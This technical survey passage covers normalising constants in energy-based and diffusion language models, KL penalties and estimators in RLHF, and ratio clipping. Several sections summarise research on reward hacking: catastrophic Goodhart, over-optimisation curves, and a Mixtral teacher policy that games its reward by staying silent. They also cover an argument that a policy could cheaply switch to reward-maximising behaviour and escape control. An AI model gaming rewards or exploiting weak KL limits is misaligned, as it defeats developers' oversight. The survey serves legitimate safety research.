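The reverse estimate isn't always a lower bound for the original model. Another of their networks wrongly put 93% of its probability on a single configuration of its hidden units. Short annealing runs produced more varied digits than the network itself would have, so they gave real digits a higher likelihood and the reverse estimate came out too high.

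When mixing is slow, the random moves rarely get from one group of likely outputs to another, which can also make a wrong estimate look precise. Neal tested a six-dimensional distribution with two separate peaks. The narrower peak held two thirds of the probability, but only 27 of 1,000 runs ended there. Those runs had very large weights, so the estimate of $Z$ was still reasonable, at 0.000766 with a standard error of 0.000127, compared with a true value of 0.000744.

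With only 100 runs, there was a 7% chance that none would find the narrow peak. Neal simulated this by taking 100 runs that had all ended at the wide peak. Their estimate was 0.000228, less than a third of the true value. Its standard error was 0.000020, so the estimate was wrong by about 26 standard errors. Using two or four times as many stages hardly changed how many runs found the narrow peak.

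Reverse runs would reveal this mistake only if some of them started from the narrow peak. Those runs would give a $Z$ of roughly 0.02, far above the forward estimate. But if an engineer took the starting points from a sampler that had found only the wide peak, the reverse runs would give about 0.00025, close to the incorrect forward estimate.

### Text models with an energy correction

$Z$ is much easier to estimate if the energy only corrects a model that already has exact probabilities. Deng and colleagues multiply an ordinary language model's probability by $e^{-E(x)}$, where $E$ is a second network trained to give low energy to human text and high energy to the language model's own text. $Z$ can then be estimated without annealing, by averaging $e^{-E(x)}$ over continuations sampled from the language model.

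With 100,000 samples, Deng and colleagues estimated that their best model's perplexity on news text was between 12.10 and 12.16, compared with 14.89 for the language model alone. The difference between the two limits amounts to only 0.2 nats over 40 tokens. Both limits are estimates that hold only with enough samples, but Deng and colleagues could check them at the last position, where trying every token in the vocabulary is feasible, and found close agreement.

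The correction depends on a strong underlying language model. To generate text, Deng and colleagues draw 10,000 continuations from the language model and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. If good continuations are too rare to appear among the 10,000, the energy cannot select them. Because the pool is finite, the sampler's distribution also differs slightly from the one the formula defines.

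*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea at every step of a masked diffusion language model, which otherwise predicts all the missing tokens independently. The model's lower bound on the log-likelihood (the ELBO) then contains $-\log Z$ at each step. If sampling underestimates $\log Z$, the computed bound can exceed the true log-likelihood, so the paper uses an estimator that overestimates $\log Z$ given enough samples. On web text, the energy correction lowered the upper bound on perplexity from 23.83 to 21.52 with a trained energy network, and to 20.49 with an existing autoregressive model as the energy.

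One variant doesn't need $Z$ because it scores each missing token given only the tokens to its left, so the probabilities automatically add up to one. It reaches 17.58, almost the same as the autoregressive model's 17.56. But when applied to a known text, this is the autoregressive model's own calculation, so we can infer little about the diffusion sampler from the close match. In its most efficient setting, that sampler compares only two candidates per step and uses the energy for only the first fifth of the process.

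### Energy-based policies and transformers

Soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, defines a policy proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\alpha$ is a temperature, so the energy is $-Q/\alpha$. With a few discrete actions, $Z$ is a sum that can be computed exactly, which makes every tool in the table above usable, but with continuous actions it is an integral that has to be estimated for each state.

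*Implicit behavioural cloning* learns an energy function from human demonstrations and has the robot search for the action with the lowest energy. The search does not need $Z$, but if it always finds the same action, the robot's policy gives that action a probability of one. An importance ratio computed from $e^{-E}/Z$ would be based on a more random policy than the one the robot follows.

Energy-based transformers extend the search for low energy to language and images. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train a network that assigns an energy to a context paired with a candidate prediction. The model starts from a random candidate and changes it step by step to lower the energy. The training loss depends only on the final prediction, so even with an exact value of $Z$, the probabilities $e^{-E}/Z$ could not be trusted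 to match how often different outputs occur in the data.

For text, however, the candidate is itself a probability distribution over the next token, so the final candidate provides normalised probabilities. Gladstone and colleagues report an ordinary perplexity of 33.4 on the training corpus, compared with 31.4 for a standard transformer. The model's probabilities depend on the random starting point and the number of steps, so an auditor would have to use the same settings as the product.

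The model can also produce several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. This passes the cancellation test because all candidates share a context, so the unknown normalising constant is the same for each. In experiments by Gladstone and colleagues, the improvement from choosing among five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14% as training went on. Their models were small and trained on about a thousandth of the data used for leading models at the time.

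Energy has also been interpreted as uncertainty, which is harder to justify. In two example texts, easy tokens such as "the" and "but" had lower energies than harder ones such as "fox" and "problem". But each token has a different context, and training does not fix the energy's offset in each context, so these energies may not be comparable. The pattern may be useful in practice, but two examples are not enough to support using one energy threshold for every context.

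### Learning energy differences instead of $Z$

Two training methods from 2026 avoid $Z$ by comparing replies to the same prompt. Both start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} = -\log Z(x)$$

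The right-hand side is the same for every reply to prompt $x$. *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Shankar, 2026) subtracts the equation for one reply from the equation for another, which removes $Z$. It then trains the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two left-hand sides. For example, if a good reply has reward 1, a bad one has reward 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, training should multiply the odds of the good reply over the bad one by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The replies can come from any source that covers what the policies might produce, and the method needs no importance weights.

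The equation still contains the policy's own log-likelihood, and Shankar notes that a difference of ELBOs doesn't bound the intended loss in either direction. The preferred version combines the ELBO with an upper bound to put a ceiling on the loss. In practice, sampling biases the upper bound downwards, as it does in SPG, so the ceiling is not strict.

With LLaDA-8B, this version scored 83.1% on school mathematics problems with replies of up to 256 tokens, compared with 76.7% before training and 82.5% for the best of three earlier methods. Shankar took the earlier methods' scores from other papers. Training on a fixed dataset reached only 68.5%. This was better than the 58.2% from a standard preference-learning method, but below the original model's scores, which ranged from 68.7% to 78.2% depending on the length of its replies.

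*Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs via Energy-Based Gibbs Alignment* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diffusion-Gibbs Alignment, a method that trains a separate energy network. Given two replies to the same prompt, the network learns to assign a lower energy to the one with the higher reward. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies, so $Z$ never appears. The method then samples a group of replies to a prompt and gives each a weight proportional to $e^{-E/\alpha}$. If four replies have energies of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, as in the robot example, but the normalising sum runs over the four samples instead of all possible replies. The diffusion model then trains on these replies with its usual loss, and replies with larger weights count for more.

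This raised LLaDA-8B's score on the same kind of problems from 78.2% to 84.8%, with replies of up to 512 tokens. When Fan and colleagues used raw rewards instead of learned energies for the weights, the score was 79.2%. They attribute the difference to the energies being smoother than the rewards, which often only distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In a plot of 2,000 replies, correct replies had an average energy of −2.7 and incorrect ones 1.6, and 96.7% of the replies in the lowest-energy quarter were correct. The replies came from many prompts, although the training loss would have allowed a different constant to be added to the energies for each prompt. Energies can therefore be comparable across prompts in practice, but users have to check this on their own data.

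Diffusion-Gibbs Alignment avoids computing $Z$ but gives up any measure of how probable a reply is. Its energies approximate negative rewards, so a low energy means that a reply is probably good, not that the policy is likely to produce it. The usual diffusion loss is still a surrogate for the log-likelihood. To keep the policy close to a reference model, Fan and colleagues compare the two models' predictions at the masked positions of partly masked replies. This takes little computation, but it doesn't measure the KL divergence between the models' distributions over the complete replies that users see.

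## What does a KL penalty protect against when probabilities are exact?

Developers rarely have a reward that measures exactly what they want from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer, and it gives some bad replies high scores. Training only to maximise this reward tends to make the language model produce those replies, which is a form of reward hacking. A KL penalty discourages this, but even with exact probabilities the protection is limited, because the penalty for a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of how rare it was under the reference model.

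### The objective and its optimum

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual RLHF objective. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. As in the energy-based methods above, the best possible policy is

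$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this equation for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

$\beta$ determines how far a reward can shift the odds. Suppose a program checks answers and gives a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e \approx 2.7$. With $\beta = 0.04$, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites as a common value for this kind of training, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. If the only output that earned the reward were a trick that the reference model produces once in a billion replies, the optimal policy would use it 98.6% of the time.

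The case for the penalty is that reward models learn from replies similar to the reference model's, so their scores should be most accurate there. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe keeping the policy in this region as the penalty's main purpose. The KL divergence also limits how common any behaviour can become. If the reference model shows a behaviour with probability $q$ and the new policy with probability $p$, then

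$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is zero, the right-hand side is infinite for any positive $p$, so a finite divergence rules the behaviour out. But if $q$ is $10^{-12}$, a policy can show the behaviour in half of its replies with a divergence of only 13 nats.

### Over-optimisation curves

The first careful measurements found little benefit from the penalty itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to climb. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial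 policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a' - b' d)$$

The second formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants depend on the reward model and its training data. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

Runs with different KL penalties reached the same gold score at the same KL divergence. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much like ending training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the smaller model's score without measurably raising the gold score, widening the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the safety of a 10-nat budget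 for one method is little evidence that it is safe for another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained with DPO and similar methods.

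Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the true reward can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward and $\rho$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $\rho = 1$, 600 comparisons support a budget of only 7.1 nats, and 300,000 support 13.3. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling on improvement by 37%. Drifting beyond the supported budget cannot raise the ceiling at all, and leaves more room to exploit errors.

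The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the results fit the predicted dependence on data well. For the smallest reward models, though, the results were consistent with both $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The experiments tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled replies rather than reinforcement learning.

### Three estimates of the divergence

Developers have to estimate the KL divergence from samples even when every likelihood is exact. Let $w = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for a reply $y$ drawn from the current policy. The three common estimates, which go back to a note by John Schulman, are

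$$k_1 = \log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = \log w + \frac{1}{w} - 1$$

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence exactly, while $k_2$ is biased. Many developers prefer $k_3$ because it usually varies less between samples and is never negative.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate with the right value can have the wrong gradient. The estimate can go in the *reward*, where it is subtracted from the reply's score as a fixed number, or in the *loss*, where the software differentiates it directly. The table gives the gradients with respect to the log-odds of "Never" for the cleaning-product example, where the reference model begins with "Never" or "Sure" with probability 0.5 each and the new policy begins with "Never" a tenth of the time. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative value makes "Never" more likely.

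| Estimate | Value for "Never" | Value for "Sure" | Average value | Average gradient, in the loss | Average gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −1.61 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.20 |
| $k_2$ | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| $k_3$ | 2.39 | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| True KL divergence | | | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Of the six combinations, only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss are right. With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds noise but has no effect on average, because the software accounts for how the policy scores the sampled reply but does not account for how the policy affects which replies are sampled. Tang and Munos (2025) proved this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and pointed to open-source projects that may be affected, including TRL and Open Instruct.

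They also showed that using $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO's published pseudocode, gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two policies swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results. (Tang and Munos call the swapped version "reverse" KL, while most other papers use that name for the original.) Minimizing either KL without a reward leads back to the reference model, but with a reward the two lead to different policies.

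The swap matters a great deal for safety because the swapped divergence mainly penalises a policy for abandoning what the reference model does, and hardly at all for how strange the replacement is. Suppose a policy shows some behaviour half of the time, and the reference model shows it with probability $10^{-12}$. The intended divergence is 13 nats and grows as the reference model's probability shrinks, while the swapped divergence stays at 0.69 nats.

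Using $k_3$ in the reward is worse, because in the example it pushes the policy further from the reference model. It applies a penalty of 2.39 to "Never", the word the policy should use more often. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination led to collapse when training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Runs with $k_1$ in the loss were unstable at several penalty strengths, and runs with $k_3$ in the loss were stable. The best results, on mathematics and on unrelated science questions, came from $k_1$ in the reward, the only one of the four combinations tested that has an unbiased gradient.

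Most implementations penalise each token separately, but in a long reply an early token also changes which tokens follow. For example, a first word in French may add little to the penalty by itself but lead to a reply in which every sentence is unlikely under the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a per-token loss misses this later effect. Adding $k_1$ to the reward would normally solve this, but GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of replies, which distorts any penalty included in them. Yao and colleagues therefore add up the log-ratios from each token onwards and subtract the sum after the division. In their main experiment on mathematics, the policy drifted less and solved more problems within 16 attempts.

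### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even with a correct implementation, a small KL divergence can allow an enormous rise in the measured reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward's distribution under the reference model is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, a policy can have a mean reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

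For example, suppose that a reward model mistakenly gives a reward of $10^6$ to some outputs that have a total probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference model. A new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.230 - 0.010 = 0.22$$

For 0.22 nats, the mean reward rises by 10,000. An estimate from 100 replies would miss these outputs 37% of the time.

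If even higher rewards exist, the same gain requires less KL divergence. The table assumes that a reward of $t$ or more has probability $t^{-2}$ under the reference model.

| Reward | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the new policy | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 10,000 | 0.22 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 |
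| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-20}$ | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 0.00003 |

The theorem fails for light tails because producing very high rewards even occasionally requires a large KL divergence. With an exponential tail, a reward of $10^6$ would have a probability of $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 10,000 nats.

In the heavy-tailed case, almost all of the policy's replies are unchanged, so their true quality hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove only that such policies exist, and training may well find others, but those need not be better. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that moved all probability onto the mistaken outputs in the example would incur a KL penalty of 27.6 nats and receive a reward of a million.

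Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written, the larger one's rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its results on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The highest-reward text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would have raised the mean reward by only about 0.02.

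This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, and a light-tailed reward doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error. The theorem that a light-tailed error is harmless also assumes that the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption is false in practice, and they suspect that this is why Gao's gold scores fell even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

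Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the theorem's extreme case, but it can remove real information, for instance from an agent that trades shares and should account for huge losses. It also doesn't prevent reward hacking in general, as the billion-to-one trick with a maximum reward of 1 showed.

### When the reference model is an imitator

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference model, but developers usually trust the people whose text the model learned to imitate, not the model itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that closeness to an imitator does not guarantee closeness to the people. Suppose that a trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training standard.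 A policy identical to the imitator incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

Such errors are reasonable for a careful imitator, because its data can't rule out that the person would behave very differently in an unfamiliar situation. For example, the person might act normally until some new event occurs and from then on do whatever maximises reward. This hypothesis fits all past data as well as the hypothesis that the person always acts normally, so an ideal Bayesian imitator has to give it some weight. If its description is 20 bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. A policy can then switch to maximising reward and add only about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, no matter how long it continues.

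More training data helps little. It rules out switches triggered by events that have already happened, but there are always new events that are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL budget hardly grows.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. The policy played a teacher, a copy of the base model played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. With a total KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the policy learned to output nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a safe, neutral score. It used most of its budget at the start, after which the base model itself tended to continue the silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching as better in 89% of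 comparisons, and in 85% when the policy's budget was only 10 nats.

A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour incurs only a small KL penalty relative to an imitator. It doesn't test the more worrying claim that an advanced agent would use this to escape control. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build.

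### Stronger penalties and pessimism

One response is to charge more for rare behaviour. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

For the policy that produces the mistaken million-reward outputs 1% of the time, it is about $10^8$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the measured reward has a correlation of $c$ with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. They prove that the true reward must have improved if the measured reward has risen by more than

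$$\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the measured reward's standard deviation under the reference model. The error in the example has a standard deviation of about 1. If the true reward also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the error, the factor in front of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 1. The penalty is then 10,000 and cancels the whole gain.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the median true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. Having a penalty mattered far more than its type, and the two penalties' medians differed by less than the spread between KL runs. The experiment also qualifies Gao and colleagues' result that a KL penalty may do no better than stopping training at the right time, because it shows that training with neither can leave the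 model with a much lower true reward than it started with.

The choice of what to compare made a larger difference in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a KL penalty on individual doses left the true reward slightly below the reference policy's, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences between the states that the trained and reference policies reach cut the losses by about a third, with either divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot's single reply, but not for agents that act over many turns.

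Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line. Their guarantee requires the preference data to cover only the good policy one hopes to match, whereas methods without such pessimism need data covering every policy training might consider. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that Rényi divergences, a family related to the chi-squared divergence, prevent unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the million-reward example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 18 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.22.

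These penalties only partly answer the imitation argument. They increase the penalty for a behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of one in a million, but they still don't penalise copying the imitator's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted person. If the true hypothesis is among them, a policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the person. The imitator's probabilities no longer add up to one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator for a large model.

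Pessimism about the reward is easier to implement. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly pick the replies that a reward model scores highest and train the model to score them lower relative to ordinary replies, while still matching the human preference data. With best-of-$n$ sampling on a summarisation task, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. The policy performed well despite a high KL divergence, so a large divergence alone isn't evidence of reward hacking. But the method's guarantee covers only behaviour that the preference data represent, and the tests were on summaries and film reviews.

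### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. Recipes published since then vary more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, still describes the penalty as typical when the reward comes from a learned model. GRPO, the common starting point for training on answers that a program can check, includes it as a $k_3$ loss, and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept a KL term with a corrected estimator. The basic recipe in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* has no KL penalty, and the paper adds one, with $\beta = 1$, only as a stress test.

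A checking program leaves fewer reward errors to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens the original reason for the KL penalty, limiting reward hacking. Dropping the penalty also avoids running the reference model on every reply. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), nothing in the objective refers to the original model, so training can erase abilities that the reward doesn't test. Shah and colleagues also found that a KL penalty can stabilise training when the replies come from an outdated version of the policy.

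Other recipes keep the penalty but move the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own weights. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically resets the reference to the current policy, which worked better than weakening the penalty from the start or reducing it on a schedule. A penalty with a moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but sets no fixed limit on how far it can drift from the model that developers originally trusted. To measure that drift, an auditor has to keep a copy of the original model and compute the KL divergence from it separately.

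## Do KL penalties and ratio clipping still work on approximate likelihoods?

KL penalties and ratio clipping can still stabilise training when a model's likelihoods are approximate, and a KL penalty clearly reduces reward hacking in image generators. There is much less evidence that either method keeps a model within a known distance of its reference model. A formula that works with exact probabilities can become useless or harmful when a surrogate replaces them.

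### What ratio clipping does

In GRPO and similar algorithms, a reply's *advantage* $A$ is its reward minus the average reward of the replies to the same prompt. If $r$ is the importance ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the reply, training maximises

$$\min\left(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$. The update from a good reply ($A > 0$) raises that reply's probability until $r$ reaches 1.2. Above 1.2 the expression is constant, so the reply stops contributing to the update. A bad reply ($A < 0$) stops contributing once $r$ falls below 0.8. Clipping does not bring a ratio back once it has left the range, and updates from other replies can push it out further.

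Clipping also compares the policy only with its own recent version. If each of a hundred rounds raises a reply's probability by 20%, the reply ends up about 80 million times more likely. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the trusted reference model, so developers who drop it and keep clipping have no limit on total drift.

### Ratios for diffusion language models

KL penalties and ratio clipping both need a likelihood ratio, and developers of diffusion language models have to choose a surrogate for it. They also have to decide whether to compute one ratio per token, as GRPO does, or one for the whole reply. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests two surrogates with each kind of ratio by training LLaDA-8B-Instruct on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

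| Surrogate likelihood | One ratio per token | One ratio per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (one pass, everything masked) | Failed to learn | Failed to learn |
| ELBO | Learned at first, then collapsed | Learned quickly and reached the highest reward |

The mean-field estimate ignores the tokens the model has already placed, which matters a lot in a puzzle where every digit constrains the others. The reason the token-level ELBO collapses is less obvious, since the same values work when summed. Ou and colleagues point out that only the sum is a bound on a log-likelihood, and a single token's share of it is not a log-probability.

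The way developers estimate the ELBO makes this worse. When an estimate masks 10 of 200 tokens, it multiplies the log-probabilities of those 10 by 20 to make up for the 190 it left out. If training has raised one masked token's log-probability by 0.05, its share of the ELBO rises by 1, and its ratio becomes 2.7 instead of 1.05. The 190 unmasked tokens get a ratio of 1, whether or not their probabilities have changed. These errors average out when the terms are summed, but the token-level method takes the exponential of each term first, which prevents them from averaging out.

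Using one ratio per reply creates a different problem, because small differences per token add up. An ELBO difference of 0.05 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 200 tokens, which gives a ratio of about 22,000. Ou and colleagues found such ratios unusable, so their method, ESPO, divides the total difference by the number of tokens before taking the exponential. In this example, that reduces the ratio to 1.05.

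Dividing by the number of tokens makes training stable but changes what clipping limits. Clipping now applies to the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the likelihood of a 200-token reply can grow by a factor of $1.2^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{15}$, before clipping takes effect.

ESPO raised LLaDA's average Sudoku accuracy from 15.7% to 86.0%, while d1, which uses token-level mean-field ratios, reached 22.2%. On two sets of mathematics problems, ESPO gained 6.1 and 2.5 points over the untrained model. The Sudoku scores depend heavily on the prompt. ESPO raised the accuracy of another diffusion model, Dream-7B, from 8.5% to 71.8% when the model had room to write out its reasoning. With a different prompt and a limit of 24 tokens, Dream-7B solved 98.1% of puzzles without ESPO. Much of the Sudoku gain may therefore come from learning to get from written reasoning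 to a correctly formatted answer.

### Why only one KL estimate trained stably

ESPO's KL penalty uses the total ELBO difference without dividing by length, so the choice among the three standard KL estimates matters even more than with exact likelihoods. $k_1$ is the log-ratio, $k_2$ is half the square of the log-ratio, and $k_3$ contains the exponential of the negative log-ratio. The values for the 200-token reply are below.

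| ELBO of the reply | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats higher under the reference model | −10 | 50 | about 22,000 |
| 10 nats higher under the new policy | 10 | 50 | 9 |

The derivative of each estimate with respect to the new policy's ELBO measures how strongly a reply affects the update. Its magnitude is 10 in both rows for $k_2$, but for $k_3$ it is about 22,000 in the first row and 1 in the second, so a single reply of the first kind can outweigh thousands of others. Ou and colleagues saw rare, extreme spikes in both the $k_3$ estimate and the gradient, and the reward stayed low throughout. The imbalance is also the reverse of what safety needs, since a reply that has become far more likely than it was under the reference model hardly affects the update.

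With $k_2$, training was stable and reached the highest reward. But $k_2$ alone doesn't explain ESPO's success. When Ou and colleagues replaced $k_3$ with $k_2$ in d1, Sudoku accuracy with 256-token replies fell from 24.1% to 23.1%, compared with 84.7% for ESPO.

Stable training also does not guarantee that the model stays close to its reference. Around step 2,500 of a successful Sudoku run, the reward and the estimated divergence both jumped. Ou and colleagues interpret this as the model discovering the rules of the puzzle and moving decisively away from its reference. The drift was useful here, but the penalty did not prevent it. A developer cannot read $k_2$ as a distance in nats, because if every reply had a log-ratio of 10, the true divergence would be 10 and $k_2$ would be 50.

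The failure of $k_1$ is the most instructive. With exact likelihoods, $k_1$ in the loss has no effect on average. In this experiment the $k_1$ estimate fell far below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the reward collapsed. Ou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing constraint, but the ELBO suggests a further cause. Let $g$ be the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO, so that $\mathrm{ELBO} = \log \pi - g$. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the gradient of $\log \pi$ is zero, because probabilities have to keep adding up to one. What remains is

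$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla\, \mathrm{ELBO}(y)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla g(y)\right]$$

A $k_1$ penalty in the loss lowers the ELBO of the policy's own replies. On average, it can do this only by widening the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, so the estimated divergence falls without any corresponding change in the policy.

### When the gap drifts during training

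*Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart* finds that ordinary reward training can also widen the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. An update that lowers a bad reply's ELBO may loosen the bound without making the reply less likely. Once the gap is large, part of every update changes the gap, and the policy no longer moves in the direction that would raise the reward fastest.

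The paper demonstrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes two tokens, each A or B, and starts with a gap of zero. The reward is 1 for AB and BB, 0.8 for AA and 0.7 for BA. The gap for AA grew large over 1,500 updates that used the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood, as FPO does. With SPG, which uses an upper bound for bad replies, the gap was smaller but still substantial.

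The proposed remedy, DiPOD, adds a small term to each update that raises the ELBO of the policy's own samples. By the equation above, this narrows the gap on average without changing the output distribution. Putting $k_1$ in the loss does the exact opposite, which is consistent with the collapse that Ou and colleagues observed. In the two-token model, DiPOD's term kept the gap small for both FPO and SPG.

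A drifting gap is particularly bad for a KL budget. If the new policy's gap widens while the reference model's stays the same, the estimated divergence is too low by the same amount. The policy could then exceed its budget without the developer noticing.

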